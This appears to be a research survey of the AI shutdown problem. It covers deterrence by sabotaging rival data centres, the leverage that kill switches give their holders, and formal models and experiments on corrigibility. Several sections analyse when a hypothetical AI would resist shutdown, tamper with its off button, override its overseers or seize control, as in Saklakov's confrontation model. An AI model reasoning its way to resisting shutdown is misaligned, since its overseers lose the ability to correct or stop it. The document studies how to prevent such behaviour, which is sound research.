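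*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of the system. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spies and insiders who quietly corrupt training, move on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so hold back from pursuing such a project. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

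A state may be willing to sabotage a project without being able to deter it. Take the two states from the bargaining example, where the leader would have 95 points after finishing its system and the rival 5. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves them with 50 points each, apart from 10 points of damage to the leader, and that retaliation costs the rival 10 points whether or not the sabotage works. If $s$ is the chance of success, the rival gains from trying when

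$$5 + 45s - 10 > 5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > 22\%$$

If the leader holds back, it gets 50 points. If it races, it expects $95(1-s) + 40s$ points, so it holds back only when $s$ is above about 82%. Between 22% and 82%, the leader races and the rival attacks. Repeated attacks could close much of this gap, since five independent attacks with a 30% chance of success each have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But there may not be time for five attacks if AI improves very quickly.

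A project is much easier to shut down by force if its data centres are all in one place. A single enormous site depends on a few power connections that a satellite can see, and large transformers often take more than a year to replace. If the project is instead spread over 20 equal sites and loses five of them halfway through a year-long training run, the remaining six months of work take eight. An attacker would need to hit many more targets, perhaps in several countries, to cause as long a delay as an attack on the single site. Corrupted training software could still affect all 20 sites, because they all run it.

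Physical attacks are therefore best suited to stopping a large training run at a concentrated site. They are much worse at shutting down a finished model, since its owner can store the weights elsewhere and run a copy on a few chips. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread out and hide its data centres, which would make it harder for inspectors, or its own legislature, to find out what is running in them.

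Critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough. Satellites may not detect a breakthrough in training methods, so a state could attack too late or bomb a harmless data centre. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that large AI projects have many employees and poor security, which gives spies many opportunities. That is plausible for today's companies, but a government project that took secrecy seriously might be much harder to infiltrate.

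Rivals also have no obvious moment to attack, because AI improves gradually, with no clear event like a missile launch. The paper suggests drawing the line at AI systems that improve AI with very little human involvement. But companies are likely to hand research over to AI gradually too, so rivals may disagree about whether anyone has crossed that line.

The risk of war is a harder objection to answer. A nuclear power whose data centre has just been bombed may not treat the attack as a limited one. Under the proposal, states would agree in advance on which responses to expect, build data centres far from cities and start with less violent measures. These steps would reduce the danger, but rivals would have to agree on rules for attacking each other. Rivals that can do that may also be able to agree on inspections, which would be a much safer way to stop a project.

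### Power over everyone who depends on the system

A switch can be useful to its holder even if they never press it. Suppose losing an AI system would cost a country $200 million a day and replacing it would take 60 days. The holder can threaten the country with a $12 billion loss, and the country may give up a great deal to avoid it. If the country could start using a substitute within two days, the threatened loss would be only $400 million.

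British users lost Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that running a model in a British data centre would not have protected them, because a foreign company can connect to the data centre and switch the service off. Under its standard contract, Anthropic owes customers nothing for losses from such a suspension. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* therefore argues that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology.

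After that order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power to shut down advanced AI and no coherent standard for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu's bill would add a standard, a report to Congress and a right of appeal. But it would leave the export-control power in place, and a government that could not meet the new standard might use that power instead. A federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so a president might well threaten a shutdown for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

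Sharing the switch makes this kind of abuse harder, but the rule that makes a real shutdown most likely also makes blackmail easiest. If renewal takes four of five governments' signatures, any two can threaten to turn the system off for everyone by refusing to sign, whereas no two could do so if stopping it took four signatures. The governments could agree that a refusal stops every licensed system, so that nobody could single out one country. But they would then hesitate to stop one dangerous model, because they would lose all their own as well.

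Users can reduce the power that a shutdown switch gives its holder without making the switch less effective. Mondaq advises businesses to have another supplier, an older model or a manual procedure ready. Businesses that do this have less to fear from a threat to cut them off, and less reason to oppose a genuine shutdown.

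## Whether an AI would let itself be switched off: the first models

A shutdown order can reach every copy of an AI system and still fail if the system resists it. Researchers began studying this problem with small mathematical models long before any system could plausibly resist. The models describe an idealised agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent takes whichever action leads to the highest number on average. Saying that the agent prefers one outcome to another means only that the first has a higher number.

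### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and it can block the switch without penalty. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 and blocking it has a value of 1, so the robot blocks it.

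This does not show that a real system would resist. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may count against resisting. If the coffee robot loses 0.2 for disobeying, blocking the switch is worth only 0.8, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 30%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.7, so the robot blocks it. Whether an agent resists therefore depends partly on how much weight it gives to obedience. Thorstad adds that a global catastrophe would ruin many goals, so an agent with such goals might welcome a shutdown that prevented the catastrophe.

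### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal argument into theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their models an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. Its power in state $s$ is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

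$R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The average runs over many possible reward functions $R$, and the fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, while one that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

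A small example shows why staying on is best for most goals. An agent can end up shut down or in one of three other final states, each with a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, so the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. With 99 other final states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries, roughly those in which the options left after staying on include a copy of the options left after shutdown.

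The theorems count possible goals and do not predict which ones developers will produce. A developer who trains a system to accept shutdown is aiming for one of the minority of goals that favour accepting it. The theorems also concern agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to systems that learn for later work. The move that leads to more power is also not always the best one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour.

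*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that decision-makers choose perfectly. It covers any decision-maker that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as its goal. This brings the theory much closer to real systems, but it still defines the tendency to seek power by counting the possible settings that lead to it.

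Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect the theory to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and showed that in some new situations most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. He is right that today's models carry lessons over to new cases, but we need experiments to find out what they carry over about shutdown.

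### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues asked what utility function would make an agent behave well around a shutdown button. They listed five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
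5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed, then rewards it for shutting down. The right size for that reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on. If shutting down earns 2, the agent gains 8 by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 50, it gains 40 by getting somebody to press the button, and it might deliberately cause harm so that its alarmed programmers do so.

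Programmers could penalise an agent for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still gain from keeping the button unpressed, so it would search for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent with no reason to look for such methods.

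### Utility indifference

A reward of exactly 10 for shutting down would remove both incentives in the example, but only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent won a lottery and then expected 100 points from carrying on, it would again have a reason to protect itself. The reward for shutting down therefore has to change with the number of points the agent expects from carrying on.

Stuart Armstrong had worked out how to do this a few years earlier, in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010). He imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator before betraying anyone. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as betraying people successfully, it would have no reason to take the detonator, and a betrayal would be easier to stop. Someone using this method must be able to adjust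 the AI's utility function, but doesn't need to understand its goals.

Soares and colleagues apply a version of this to the button. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$, which shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action $a_2$. Write $U_N$ for its normal utility and $U_S$ for a utility that rewards shutting down. The combined utility is

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

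with the correction term

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a_1]$$

If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8, so both cases are worth 10. After the lottery win, the correction is 98 and both are worth 100. The agent will therefore not give up any value to change the chance that someone presses the button. It still shuts down if someone does, because the correction depends only on its first action and can't affect how it ranks its final actions.

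### Why an indifferent agent neglects the button

The correction also compensates the agent for damage it does to its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent on a building project writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose it costs the agent 1 point of extra work to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. With invented values, its choice looks like this:

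| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Value if somebody presses, before correction | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Value if somebody presses, after correction | 99 | 100 |

The agent saves itself the work and builds machinery that nobody can stop, so the design completely fails the fourth requirement. The agent would do the same if the loss were a million points, because the correction would grow to match it. For the same reason, it would not use any resources to repair a broken button.

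Another fault is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because both cases are worth the same to it. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But suppose the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays up only after heads, so the average value without a press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

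Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might prevent the trick with the arm. They are less hopeful about fixing the neglect, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent. They are also unsure how much effort an agent should put into keeping itself stoppable. An agent that put this above everything else might waste enormous resources checking its button again and again.

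### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist, but it has no reason to help either. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a machine that would positively benefit from having a working switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth $u$ to the human. The human knows $u$ and the robot does not. The robot can do one of three things:

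- It can act at once, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[u]$ on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and defer to the human, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human allows the action when $u$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$. Whatever $u$ turns out to be, $\max(u,0)$ is at least as large as $u$ and at least as large as 0. Taking averages gives

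$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks $u$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose $u$ is +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2. Acting at once has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If the robot defers, the human blocks the action when it is bad, and the expected utility is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. If the switch were broken, the robot could do no better than 4, so it would give up as much as 4 in expected utility to repair it, whereas an agent built on utility indifference would give up nothing.

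The robot defers because the human's decision gives it information about $u$. It would do better to protect itself from being switched off at random, for example by lightning, because that would give it no such information.

### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of mistakes. The simplest is a human who makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever the action is worth. In the example, deferring is then worth

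$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e$$

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot overrides the human once $e$ is above one third.

Wängberg and colleagues let the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad, and the robot then has more reason to defer to a careless overseer than to a very cautious one. If the human blocks every bad action but also more than half of the good ones, deferring is worth less than 4, and the robot stops asking. If the human allows every action, deferring is worth exactly 4, the same as acting without asking, so the robot loses nothing by continuing to ask.

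The robot also becomes less tolerant of human error as it learns. Suppose experience makes it 99% sure that the action is worth +10 and leaves a 1% chance of −20. Acting is then worth 9.7, and deferring to a person with error rate $e$ is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so the robot overrides anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. This does little harm if the robot is right to be so sure, but if it is wrong, people can't switch it off when they need to.

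Designers can't avoid this by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

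### When the person at the switch is selfish

The game also assumes that the human uses the off switch for the good of everyone the action affects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of adding a second human to future work. The next step extends their game, but it is not one of their results, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an action is worth −20 to society as a whole but +5 to the controller who holds the off switch. A perfectly deferential machine proposes the action and waits for the controller to decide. The controller gains 5 by allowing the action and nothing by switching the machine off, so the action goes ahead. Society loses 20, although the switch works and nobody has made a mistake. In the earlier threshold example, a deferential system would keep running whenever the chance of disaster was between 1% and 25%, although society would be better off if it stopped.

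A machine that served society instead would treat a selfish controller much like a mistaken one. If the controller's interests led to the wrong choice in 40% of cases, deferring would be worth $8 - 12 \times 0.4 = 3.2$, which is less than 4, so the machine would override the controller. That might be good for society if the machine judged correctly, but the machine would no longer be corrigible, and people who couldn't check its judgement would see it ignoring its off switch.

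So a corrigible system won't resist being stopped, but its controller still decides whether to stop it, and may decide selfishly or in the public interest. Giving a second switch to someone who bears society's losses would stop the harmful action, because that person would lose by allowing it. But anyone with a switch could also block an action that was good for society and slightly bad for them.

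### Wrong beliefs and missing information

The robot's reason to defer depends on beliefs about value that its programmers gave it, and Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that errors in those beliefs can remove its incentive to obey. Suppose the programmers in the example left out the possibility that the action could do harm, so the robot is certain that $u$ is +10. It then expects 10 from acting and $10(1-e)$ from deferring, so it overrides any human who could err. Pressing the switch can't correct the robot's belief, because a robot that gives harm a probability of zero takes every press as a human mistake.

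Soares and colleagues had described a similar failure, in which programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and assume that they can complain if it does something alarming. The AI is unsure which drugs satisfy people most and is willing to learn that from them. But it will resist being turned off by people who want it to stop drugging everyone, because it is certain of the goal itself. Hudson (2026) makes the related point in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to serve a human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

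Deference can also fail when the beliefs are correct. Hudson reports that Garber and colleagues showed in 2024 that, when information is only partial, a request to shut down does not necessarily mean that shutting down is best. In an invented example, a robot has privately tested a plan and the human has privately seen a warning sign. Given the warning, the plan is worth +3 if it passed the test and −30 if it failed. The human doesn't know the result, thinks a pass and a failure are equally likely, and so would press the off switch. A robot that knows the plan passed, and that it would be worth even more without a warning, does better by going ahead without asking, even though the human is rational and wants the same thing.

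The robot could report the test result, which works if the human can understand and check it. The more the robot's knowledge exceeds the human's, the less often the human will be able to do this.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 whether some other ordinary kind of preference might do better. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad sets out the first of his theorems, which makes six assumptions about the agent:

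- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- Swapping one prize in a gamble for another that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
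- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen if the button stays up, and will try to cause one if it prefers what will happen after a press. For example, if the agent values the future at 10 with the button up and at 4 with it pressed, and the chance of a press is 50%, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. If tampering cuts the chance to 10%, the expected value rises to 9.4, so the agent tampers.

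An agent would have no reason to tamper with the shutdown button if it had no preference between the future where the button is pressed and the one where it isn't. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is unlikely if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options or finds them exactly equal. For example, if both futures are worth 10 and the one where the button stays unpressed improves to 10.01, the agent has a reason to tamper. His third theorem shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the button. This is a problem for developers, who want systems that can work towards distant goals. Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences.

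Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it shows much about catastrophe, because the theorem leaves out that people have asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an emphatic request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and it may change which future the agent prefers. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button after such a request, so the sixth assumption would not hold.

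This reply works for an agent that gives people's wishes enough weight and treats their warnings as informative. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects a catastrophe has to argue that AI systems will lack these qualities, and Thornley's theorem does not show that they will. But developers can't yet verify that a system has these qualities, and a shutdown button is most needed when a system lacks them. The theorem gives good reason to doubt that such a system would leave its button alone.

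### When an AI would fight its overseers

Tampering with a button usually carries some cost, and a model published in January 2026 puts numbers on when it would be worth paying. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward $r$ in every period that it runs. In each period its overseers shut it down for good with probability $p$. Alternatively it can seize control at once, at a cost $C$, and then run forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two choices are worth

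$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad V_{\text{fight}} = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and fighting is worth $99 - C$, where $C$ is the penalty for fighting. The AI therefore fights if $C$ is below about 48.75, or nearly 49 periods' reward. A less patient AI with $\gamma = 0.9$ that faces a 10% chance of shutdown fights only if $C$ is below about 3.7. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 50% chance, the AI would not fight even if $C$ were zero, because seizing control uses up a period in which it could have earned its reward. As in Thornley's third theorem, a more patient AI is more dangerous.

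The overseers in the model know all this. They can safely leave the AI on if it would lose by fighting, and both sides then do well. But if it would lose nothing by fighting, they expect an attack and try to shut it down first, so Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible in that case. The argument depends on overseers acting as soon as fighting becomes worthwhile for the AI. A controller who profits from the system and doubts the danger might well leave it running, and then the AI would attack first.

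Saklakov also shows that an aligned AI never fights, but this follows directly from the model's assumption that alignment imposes an enormous penalty for fighting. The claim that almost every goal leads an AI to resist is also too strong. It rests on Turner and colleagues, who claim this only for most goals under certain conditions. In the example with four final states, a quarter of the goals favoured shutdown.

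The results change a great deal if the overseers rarely use the switch. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per period instead of 1%, the patient AI fights only when its losses from fighting would be below about 8. Overseers could therefore make peace more likely by promising to use the switch only in an emergency, if the AI had reason to believe them. But an AI that expected them to declare an emergency soon would have the strongest reason to fight.

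The most doubtful assumption is that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If it works only half the time and failure means immediate shutdown, fighting is worth $49.5 - C$, less than the 50.25 from cooperating, so even the patient AI never tries. If $C$ is zero, it gains from trying once the chance of success is above about 51%. A selfish AI might therefore accept every shutdown while its overseers are stronger and resist only once it is likely to win, so its good behaviour in the early years would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

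## Newer designs for AI that accepts shutdown

Thornley tried to get around his own theorems about shutdown buttons by designing an agent that leaves many pairs of futures unranked. Other researchers have tried giving obedience priority over the task, rewarding an AI as if a shutdown could not hurt it, making shutdown its goal, or giving it no goal except corrigibility.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

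*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything an agent might do and encounter before it stops. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random.

Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had valued the two flavours exactly equally, adding the chips would have made them prefer the mint. A POST agent similarly has no preference between short runs and long ones, however much either is improved.

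Thornley argues that an agent can pick at random between short and long runs without resisting shutdown half the time. He says a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting shutdown only changes the odds of a short or long run. He expects competent agents not to give anything up to change the odds between outcomes they don't rank, just as someone with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe an ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel.

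His main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip.

| | Stops after one step | Stops after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a POST agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short run and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it always allows shutdown. POST works here even though the agent's goal is badly wrong, so Thornley offers it as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give an AI the right goals or a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown.

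The proof requires that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more run lengths and better off at none. This won't always be true. If breaking into the data centre's controls also gave the agent more paperclips at every run length, the same reasoning would favour breaking in.

### Training an agent to choose at random

To train a POST agent, developers have it repeat one small task many times without any memory of earlier rounds, and pay it less for choosing the same length again. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

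$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 right away, but can reach one worth 4 only by first pressing a button that delays its shutdown. Let $\lambda$ be 0.9. If the agent takes the best coin for the length it chooses, $c/m$ is 1, so it earns 1 in the first round either way. In the second round, it earns $0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.95$ for repeating the same length and $0.9^{-0.5} \approx 1.05$ for switching. An agent that always presses the button therefore earns about 1.95 over the two rounds. An agent without a memory can't alternate on purpose, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time, which earns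 about 2.001 on average.

The difference grows as the agent repeats its choice, and by the 32nd round an agent that has never varied earns only about 0.20. The agent still has to do its job well, since pressing the button and then taking the smaller coin would halve its reward. Thornley and his colleagues proved that any agent maximising this reward over more than one round chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as it can at each.

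Thornley and others first tested the rule on simple agents in a small grid, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations. They trained agents on 976 grids, using two standard reinforcement learning methods, and tested them on 200 others. The agents collected about 74% of the coins available for the run length they chose, while ordinary agents collected 67% with one method and 64% with the other. On a measure of how randomly they chose between lengths, the new agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, and the ordinary agents scored 0. The researchers had not expected the new agents to collect more coins, and suggest that choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

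They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the two-coin choice. On 1,000 new questions, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never took a worse coin. A version with ordinary training chose the long option every time.

Another test came closer to real shutdown. In 100 scenarios, a model could influence its human overseer, which raised its expected reward but reduced oversight. The ordinary version did this 91% of the time, and the version with the new training did it 47% of the time. That is a large reduction, but 47% is close to what random choice would produce, so the model may have learned to choose at random when it should have reliably left the overseer alone. Thornley argued that a competent agent would not do this.

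In June 2026 Thornley, Cullen and colleagues announced newer results with two larger models. The new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a test, unlike anything in the training, in which models could accept a loss to influence when they were shut down. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice in more than half of the scenarios before training, and in 1% or fewer afterwards. This is better evidence that the method moves models towards accepting shutdown. But a system with a 30% chance of interfering with each shutdown would let ten in a row go ahead less than 3% of the time.

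### What a POST agent gives up

Thorstad objects that POST has a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. In the two-coin example, the POST agent chooses at random and collects 3 points on average, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the POST agent would average 51 and the ordinary agent would get 100. Thorstad compares the POST agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

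Thornley had already answered a similar charge by arguing that the dodger reasons badly because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This defends the agent's logic, but the agent still collects fewer coins. Thornley also argues that in the real world, where a run of any length is possible, the agent would behave like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. Such a person could still work hard and plan ahead. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

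Hudson worries instead that a POST agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were certain. Suppose staff have ordered a shutdown that has a 0.1% chance of failing. The agent can give up 1 point of value now to make preparations that would return 3 points if it kept running. An ordinary agent would not make them, because the average return is only 0.003 points. A POST agent that gives both lengths equal weight counts a loss of 1 point if it is shut down and a net gain of 2 if it keeps running, so it prepares for the shutdown to fail.

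### Ranking obedience above the task

A POST agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to value it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with a strict ranking of values, in which no amount of a lower value can make up for a loss of a higher one (the "non-Archimedean utilities" of the title). Its design pairs every action with an instruction to stop or continue, and keeps preferences about the task independent of preferences about stopping.

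Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works out a ranking of this sort in detail. His agent has five separate objectives, in this order:

1. Deference: propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off.
2. Switch access: leave the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: say only true things.
4. Caution: avoid actions that close off many future options.
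5. The task itself.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, and the gaps between the weights enforce the order of priority. Suppose the weights are 14 for deference, 7 for switch access, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 1 for the task, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, so acting loses 28 points on deference. It could gain at most 7 points for switch access, 12 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for the task, or 26 in total, so the agent waits. If the task could be worth 100, these weights would no longer be enough, so the design needs a limit on how much the task can count.

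Nayebi also gives a reason to keep the objectives separate. In the settings he considers, an agent can tamper with its own reward and permanently set it to more than twice the highest honest level, and some catastrophes earn a small positive reward. He proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across these settings.

Nayebi's ranked agent defers even when it knows more than the person in charge. The robot in the earlier example went ahead without asking because it had privately tested its plan. Nayebi's agent would truthfully propose the plan and accept a refusal. People will sometimes refuse a good plan, but they can rely on the agent to defer without having to judge the quality of its private information.

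A real system would have to learn the five scores from data, and would learn them imperfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure, such as acting without permission or lying, is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{planning}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights, $\varepsilon_{\text{planning}}$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best plan, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned scores. With $C = 2$ and both errors at 0.01, the limit is 10%. Another theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create further agents.

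The error term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in any situation, not the average, so the limit guarantees very little if the learned deference score is badly wrong in one unusual case that nobody tested. Nayebi correctly says that this leaves the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough situations in training, but that problem is what makes people doubt safety training.

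The switch-access score penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, even an improvement. An agent would therefore lose points for repairing a broken switch, although Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would do so.

Two more limits don't depend on learning. First, a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever continuing is expected to be worse than stopping, which the selfish company in the threshold example would not do. Second, if attackers can rewrite the agent, no general method can tell, for every possible rewritten version, whether it will ever disobey. Nayebi proves this by linking the question to the halting problem, the result that no program can tell for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Auditors can still check an agent's behaviour over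 a limited number of steps.

### Rewarding an AI as if it had refused

Hudson first described a method for converting goals in 2025, and the latest version of *Corrigibility Transformation* dates from August 2026. It treats a shutdown as one kind of update to an AI's goal. The method has three steps:

1. Give the AI a way to refuse any update at no cost.
2. For each action, have the AI predict how well its original goal would do if it took that action and refused all updates.
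3. Pay it that predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates.

In Hudson's example, an AI has to reach a target and must cross a square where a shutdown signal may appear. It can also make a detour to press a button that blocks such signals. With invented numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Original goal | After the conversion |
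|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block the signals first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block the signals first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Accepting shutdown is the worst choice under the original goal, because the AI may never arrive, but it is the best choice after the conversion. The AI gains nothing by blocking the signals, because the prediction is already calculated as if it could refuse them without loss. It also gains nothing by surviving to collect a later reward, because it considers only the reward for its present choice. It can still take the distant future into account, because the prediction covers everything that would follow that choice.

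Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't itself include keeping the same goal. Until the first update signal arrives, the converted AI also performs as well as the original. This is an important advantage over POST, because a company is much more likely to adopt a safety measure that doesn't make its product worse.

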